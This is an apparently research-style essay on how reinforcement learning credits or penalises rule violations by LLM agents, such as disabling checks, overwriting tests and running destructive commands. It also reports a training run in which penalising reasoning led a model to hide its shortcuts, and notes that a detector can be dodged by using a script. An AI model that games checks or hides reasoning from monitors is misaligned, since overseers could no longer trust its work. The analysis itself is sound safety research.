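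This is consistent with the zero average push on an incidental violation, because in the three-strategy model one logit controls the repair and the edit together. Success reinforces the combination in proportion to how often the agent uses it. A language model writes the edit as a separate series of tokens, but its parameters may still tie the edit to a familiar way of working.

Training also can't select a pattern that the agent never tries, and early penalties for a crude exploit may keep the agent from trying a subtler one that would earn more reward. Geodesic proposes to test the role of starting tendencies by giving models a trait that doesn't affect reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in their reasoning, and varying the share of rollouts that show it before training begins. Researchers could then measure how common the trait is after training, both on the training task and on tasks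 not used in training.

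## What step-level credit and explicit penalties change

Suppose a developer notices that a coding agent edits `settings.toml` more often as training goes on. The edit may raise success, or it may be more common after another choice that raises success. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring the effect by branching

The developer saves the agent's state just before the choice, then has the current model complete 100 continuations that begin with the agent turning off strict date checking and 100 that begin with it leaving the file alone. If 70 of the first set and 40 of the second succeed, the estimate of $\Delta$ is 0.3, with a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.7\times 0.3+0.4\times 0.6)/100}$, or about 0.07.

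Forcing half of the continuations to violate also reduces the number of rollouts needed to measure a violation's effect. If the agent uses a forbidden debugging tool in 5% of rollouts and the tool raises the success rate by two percentage points, separating that effect from zero by two standard deviations takes about 53,000 ordinary rollouts. It takes about 10,000 if half are forced to use the tool and half are not. For a violation that initially occurs in 0.09% of rollouts, the same split reduces the number needed nearly 280-fold.

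Comparing violators with compliers in a training log is easier but can mislead, as the 28-point gap in the two-plan example showed. Comparing outputs for the same task, as OpenAI did in the goblin case, controls for differences between tasks but not for differences in the choices made earlier in each rollout.

A log may not show whether an action helps or hurts, as Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves. Suppose the project comes in two equally common versions, and the agent can see which one it has but the log omits this. The agent always edits the file in version 1, never edits it in version 2, and always succeeds. If version 1 would have failed without the edit and version 2 works either way, the edit raises success by 50 points on average. If version 2 would have failed with the edit and version 1 works either way, the edit lowers success by 50 points on average. Both cases produce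 the same log. Branching from a saved state, with and without the edit, tells them apart because both sets of continuations start from the same version.

The developer also has to branch at the right step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that changes one step of an agent's run and reruns everything after it. Shah notes that the agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. An agent that has just written "I'll turn off the strict check" will almost certainly do so. There is hardly any choice left to measure at the edit command, so the useful place to branch is before that sentence.

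Some violations work only in combination. If disabling a check takes two edits, the first helps only as often as the model goes on to make the second. Shah handles such cases with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the possible sets of other steps. In a simulated run where two steps had to work together, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of the credit and an irrelevant third step almost none. But the single-step $\Delta$ is the relevant quantity for predicting training, because it includes how often the current model goes on to take the other steps needed.

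Restoring a coding agent's state requires matching its files and running processes as well as feeding the same text back to the model. The model's own state may still differ slightly. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that hardware rounding depends on how the system batches and splits the text, so the same context can yield slightly different token probabilities. Zhang's survey recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they vary.

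*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) warns that replaying only some actions biases the results if there was a reason for skipping the others. For example, a developer who branches only where an edit looked suspicious may learn little about the many places where edits looked harmless. Choosing contexts at random from training rollouts avoids this bias.

### Turning the comparison into credit for each step

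The same comparison can supply the training signal. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) does this for mathematical reasoning. It samples several continuations from each intermediate point of a solution, takes their average reward as the value of that point, and credits each step with the change in value. For the edit to `settings.toml`, the value before the choice is $p\,q_1+(1-p)q_0$ and the value after a violation is $q_1$. The difference is $(1-p)\Delta$, the true advantage of violating.

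This takes a lot of computation for long tasks. Sampling nine continuations from each of 64 turns would add 576 partial rollouts to each original rollout. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces that number by having a language-model judge pick one promising segment. Fresh continuations then determine how much credit the segment gets, so a poor choice by the judge wastes computation but does not itself set the credit.

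GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no extra rollouts. It finds turns in a group's existing rollouts where the agent faced the same observation, then compares the results of the different actions taken there. On average, this method is not vulnerable to the two-plan problem, even though two rollouts can reach the same observation by different routes. The comparison only replaces one baseline with another, and within each plan the new baseline is the same whether or not the agent makes the edit, so the pushes on an incidental edit still cancel.

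Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), introduced by Meulemans and colleagues in 2023, measures how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. Suppose the agent turns off strict checking in 10% of rollouts, and this raises its success rate from 40% to 70%. The overall success rate is then 43%, and 16.3% of successes contain the violation. Dividing 16.3% by 10% and subtracting 1 gives a contribution of about 0.63. Multiplying this by the success rate of 0.43 gives 0.27, which is again $(1-p)\Delta$. An incidental violation is as common among successes as among all rollouts, so its contribution is zero.

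*TACO* applies the idea to image-analysis agents that run code to crop or enlarge a picture. It makes the agent answer just before the tool call and again after considering the result. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the call's value is the second score minus the first. *TACO* uses this value to decide which parts of the rollout share the credit for the final answer. The call gets none of that credit if the agent was already right before it, and none of the blame if the agent was wrong both times.

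Besides removing noise, these rules affect whether training encourages useless calls. When the agent already has the right answer, answering directly earns credit that a useless call doesn't, so training discourages the call. When the agent has the wrong answer, answering directly earns blame that a useless call doesn't, so training encourages the call. A second part of the reward partly offsets this when other calls in the group were useful. *TACO* presents the leniency toward useless calls as a way to encourage trying tools on hard questions. The same leniency toward rule violations would encourage useless violations on tasks that the agent can't solve.

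A 7-billion-parameter model trained with *TACO* averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best competing agent of its kind. The competitors had different training data and methods, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the credit rule.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the agent's own summaries instead. The agent periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that contained important evidence. In a successful rollout, cited turns get extra credit. The bonus is larger if similar turns appear only in successful rollouts, and it disappears if they appear in failed ones too. Turns cited repeatedly in failures and never in successes can get extra blame.

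The bonus for success can reinforce an edit that has no effect on success. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time with or without the edit, makes it only once in a group, and cites it. Suppose also that the bonus multiplies credit by 1.5. The average credit for the edit is then $0.6\times0.4\times1.5-0.4\times0.6=0.12$, as if it had raised success by 12 percentage points. Once the edit is common enough to appear in both successes and failures, the rule for mixed outcomes removes the bonus. This problem is more likely with violations that look important, because an agent searching for evidence would have little reason to cite a debug-logging edit.

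On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had 83 questions, so these gains are about seven and five questions. On two other search benchmarks, the gains were 4.9 and 4.7 points.

### Do the scores find the steps that matter?

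Better task performance doesn't show that a method credits the right steps. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) tested this by branching from individual turns in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, using an agent with a 7-billion-parameter model. At each of 172 turns, Zhang compared the agent's action with four alternatives, running 16 continuations for each of the five. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

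The two sets of measurements correlated fairly well on the size of the effects (0.74) but less well on the ranking of turns by importance (rank correlation of 0.33 across all turns). Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. So 16 continuations per option are too few to classify most choices as useful or incidental, even with perfect control over the starting state.

The next experiment used credit scores to choose which turn to change in 30 failed rollouts. At the turns chosen by two of the scores, one based on the agent's confidence and the other on hindsight, an alternative action succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action. This was only 3.3 points better than choosing the turn at random and picking the alternative by the same method, with an uncertainty range from −2.1 to +13.3. A language-model judge's scores had a similar advantage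 over random choice of 3.5 points, with a range from 0 to 9.0.

These results show that an intervention based on a credit score can succeed even if the score has not identified a particularly important step. They do not show that the scores fail to identify important steps, since with 30 rollouts even a substantial advantage could go undetected. Haiyue Zhang explicitly avoids claiming that hindsight credit fails in general.

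*My FAULT* (2026) compared the step that GiGPO penalised most in each of 300 failed rollouts with the step that a judge thought had ruined the rollout. GiGPO's step usually came several steps later, and the two matched exactly in 21 cases. A late penalty falls on the consequences of a rule violation rather than on the decision to commit it. The judge's opinions are only a rough standard, though, because the best methods of this kind identify the responsible step about 14% of the time on one benchmark, according to Shah.

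Step-level credit also does not always train better agents. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 85.9% of ALFWorld tasks after training with one score for the whole rollout, and 84.6% after training with step-level scores alone. Mixing the two kinds of score in proportions that varied from step to step raised the result to 96.9%. Shuffling the mixing weights among the steps of each rollout lowered it to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps received which weights.

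### Perfect credit still rewards a useful violation

If these practical problems disappeared and a method gave every step exactly its true advantage, an incidental violation would get zero credit in every rollout, not just on average. Its own tokens would no longer cause random drift, and the lucky and unlucky attempts that Karpathy described would no longer affect it.

Under step-level credit, a useful violation would get $(1-p)\Delta$ whether the rollout succeeded or failed. If the agent turns off strict checking in 10% of rollouts ($p = 0.1$) and this raises success from 40% to 70% ($\Delta = 0.3$), the violation gets +0.27. Under uniform credit, it gets +0.57 in successful rollouts and −0.43 in failed ones, which also averages +0.27. The average update to the violation's logit is $p(1-p)\Delta$ in both cases.

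Perfect credit makes the push toward violation more reliable because every rollout raises the logit. A sampled violation raises it directly, and a sampled act of compliance gets $-p\Delta$, which lowers the probability of complying and so raises the logit too. For the forbidden debugging tool, which raises success by two points, uniform credit needs about 13,000 rollouts before the signal matches the noise, while perfect credit gives the right sign from the first rollout. Less noise also lets a developer take larger steps without making training unstable, so the violation could become common sooner.

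Normalisation could speed it up much further. Some methods, including GiGPO, divide step-level advantages by their standard deviation. In a single context with perfect credit, that standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division removes $\Delta$. A violation that raises success by 0.1 percentage points then gets as strong a push as one that raises it by 50. Noise in real estimates keeps the standard deviation from becoming so small, but the problem gets worse as the estimates improve.

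Perfect credit also leaves the indirect effects in place. Debug logging would still become more common along with plan A, and useful violations would still carry over to other tasks that share parameters.

The result changes when step-level credit comes from a judge that has the rules. In *DRACO*, a language model writes a list of criteria for each task, checks every rollout against them and identifies the steps responsible for each verdict. A step that fails all its criteria gets no credit in a winning rollout and extra blame in a losing one. Steps that comply with the rules and pass their criteria get credit in winning rollouts and no blame in losing ones.

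Suppose a developer combined this rule with an outcome reward, and the criteria included leaving `settings.toml` alone. Before any rescaling across steps, the average push would be

$$-p(1-p)\left[(1-q_1)b+q_0(1-b)\right],$$

where $b$ is the baseline. This is never positive. For the strict-checking edit, it is equivalent to lowering success by about 36 points, instead of raising it by 30. But if the violation always succeeded and compliance never did, the push would be zero, and the agent would have no incentive from this step to change in either direction. The protection comes from the rule in the judge's list, not from more accurate measurement of what caused success. In *DRACO* itself the criteria also determine the reward. Its step-level credit raised the share of completed tasks from 82.1% to 85.3% on one test set from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate nine simulated apps.

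### Charging for the violation

A penalty changes what counts as success. If the developer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the agent commits the violation, violating is worth $q_1-\lambda$ and the average push becomes

$$p(1-p)(\Delta-\lambda).$$

Any positive penalty makes an incidental violation rarer, but a useful one becomes rarer only if the penalty exceeds $\Delta$. For the strict-checking edit, where $\Delta = 0.3$, a penalty of 0.2 leaves a net benefit of 0.1, so the violation still becomes dominant but takes three times as long to do so. A penalty of 0.4 turns the benefit into a net loss of 0.1.

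The table shows the credit that violating tokens receive under three schemes, for an agent that commits each violation 10% of the time. The success rate is 50% with or without debug logging.

| Violation and result | Uniform credit | Perfect credit | Perfect credit with a penalty of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict checking off, succeeds | +0.57 | +0.27 | −0.09 |
| strict checking off, fails | −0.43 | +0.27 | −0.09 |
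| debug logging on, succeeds | +0.50 | 0 | −0.36 |
| debug logging on, fails | −0.50 | 0 | −0.36 |

Because $\Delta$ varies between contexts, a penalty that is large enough on one task may be too small on another. Overwriting the tests in the Qwen 3 4B experiment had a $\Delta$ of nearly 0.8, and the penalty that stopped it removed the entire reward for passing. If a monitor catches a fraction $d$ of violations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of compliant rollouts, the effective penalty falls from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(d-f)$. With 90% detection and 10% false alarms, the penalty for the strict-checking edit has to exceed 0.375 instead of 0.3.

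A penalty works slowly on rare violations, for the same reason that a reward does. With a step size of 0.01 and a net penalty of 0.1, reducing the single logit's violation rate from 90% to 10% takes about 27,000 rollouts, and reducing it from 10% to 1% takes another 95,000.

The developer must also decide which tokens to penalize. Subtracting the penalty from the final reward affects every earlier choice. In the two-plan example, plan A leads to debug logging 45 percentage points more often than plan B, so a penalty of $\lambda$ reduces plan A's advantage from 0.5 to $0.5-0.45\lambda$. A penalty above about 1.1 would make the agent abandon its better plan. Applying the penalty only to the tokens of the forbidden edit discourages the edit equally on average, without discouraging plan A.

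### RLVP: two channels of credit

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) combines an outcome reward with this kind of local penalty. Its motivating example is an agent that makes phone calls for people and must not, for instance, call outside business hours or skip a bank's authentication. A program checks each action against fixed rules. It penalizes the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and gives a bonus to an action that fulfils an obligation, such as checking a precondition. The outcome reward applies to the whole rollout as usual.

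The method normalises the two channels separately before adding them, so that neither overwhelms the other. If each channel is divided by its own standard deviation, the size of $\lambda$ cancels out and only the weight of the penalty channel matters. To discourage a violation in a single choice, that weight must then exceed the correlation between violating and succeeding. A correlation can't exceed 1, so equal weights would be enough to keep any violation from growing. The separate penalty channel also provides a training signal in groups where every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds.

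The first tests used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required agents to check a precondition before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a refused request. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, which also included some scripted examples of compliant behaviour, nearly all episodes were free of violations and success remained high. Without these examples and the bonuses, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and complied.

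Li and Shi then trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real commands in a container and the rules forbid destructive ones, such as deleting a database. The results are averages over five runs.

| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty channel |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

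The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. The agents with the penalty were more active, so they did not avoid violations by doing less. But both groups failed on about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would still work when breaking a rule reliably leads to success.

### When doing nothing is the best strategy

Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write computer-checked proofs, penalising it for each invalid step but giving no reward for finishing. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the surest way to avoid errors is to make no attempt. Adding a bonus for progress completely prevented the collapse in one run, but the other two still collapsed. Three training signals that contained no penalty avoided the collapse in every run.

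When violations are penalised, an outcome reward encourages an agent to attempt a task only if the expected reward from success exceeds the expected penalties. The outcome-only agent on TerminalBench succeeded 12.2% of the time and committed 3.71 violations per episode. If a developer subtracted a fixed amount from the final reward for each violation, any amount above about 0.03 would make doing nothing more rewarding than that agent's usual behaviour. Penalising the offending actions at the steps where they occur, and rewarding the compliant alternative, makes this problem easier to avoid.

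On an airline customer-service benchmark, adding general rules to the outcome reward, such as confirming before every call, made the agent stop taking risky actions that its job required. Rules written for the airline's procedures fixed this, but the agents still did no better on average than with the outcome reward alone. Much of the difficulty in these tasks was working out what the customer wanted, which no fixed rule could check.

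In another experiment, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write silently did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Every method that relied only on rewards and penalties failed because there was never a compliant rollout to reinforce. Adding one scripted demonstration was enough for training to reach a 100% success rate.

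Li and Shi also replaced the rule checker with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. This critic found every violation that the rule checker found, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Yet agents trained on its penalties committed about 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained with the rule checker, and never solved the task. Li and Shi blame the false alarms, but the formula for an imperfect monitor would not predict such a large difference, so something else may have contributed. Results with the rule checker were also uneven. The success rate averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs, which suggests that one run succeeded and two failed.

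### Did outcome training cause the violations?

The figure of 3.71 violations per episode comes from the end of training. Li and Shi do not report how often the agent broke rules at the start of training on TerminalBench, so one cannot conclude that the outcome reward taught it to break them. In the simulated tasks, almost every episode contained a violation when training began, so the share of such episodes had little room to rise. Outcome-only training therefore seems to have left most of those violations in place.

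An experiment on software repair points to the same conclusion. An 8-billion-parameter agent solved essentially none of the bugs, so the outcome reward gave it no signal. It took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the rule-based rewards, repeated failed commands and untested edits became less common, although the agent still solved nothing. The outcome reward had failed to correct these habits, but it had not created them during training.

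Li and Shi describe their rules as "outcome-neutral", meaning that breaking them does not determine whether the agent solves the task, but they also write that violations frequently improve apparent success. If the rules are outcome-neutral, $\Delta$ is zero and outcome training does not change the violation rate on average. If violations improve apparent success, $\Delta$ is positive and the rate should rise. Some rules may have a negative $\Delta$, as in the access-file task, where skipping the required steps guarantees failure. The same penalty can discourage all three kinds of violation, but it has to outweigh $\Delta$ only for those that help. Branching from the moments before the violations and plotting the violation rate from the first training step would show which kind the outcome-only agents had.

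### Penalising what the model writes

A penalty affects only the behavior it detects, and training can change what there is to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's comparison with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts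 less often, though it does not establish that the penalty made shortcuts more common.

The penalty formula shows how such a deterrent can weaken. Suppose a shortcut raises success by 30 percentage points, and the model receives a penalty of 0.4 only when it mentions the shortcut. If it stays silent 11.2% of the time, the average penalty is 0.36, enough to make shortcuts rarer. If it stays silent 36.4% of the time, the average penalty falls to 0.25, and shortcuts increase expected reward again. Throughout, a silent shortcut has a higher expected reward than a mentioned shortcut or an honest attempt.

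Checking actions instead of words makes evasion harder but not impossible. A rule checker that looks for a command that deletes a folder may miss a script that deletes the same folder. If it does, the script keeps its full $\Delta$ while the penalty suppresses the command, so training will favour the script once the agent has tried it.
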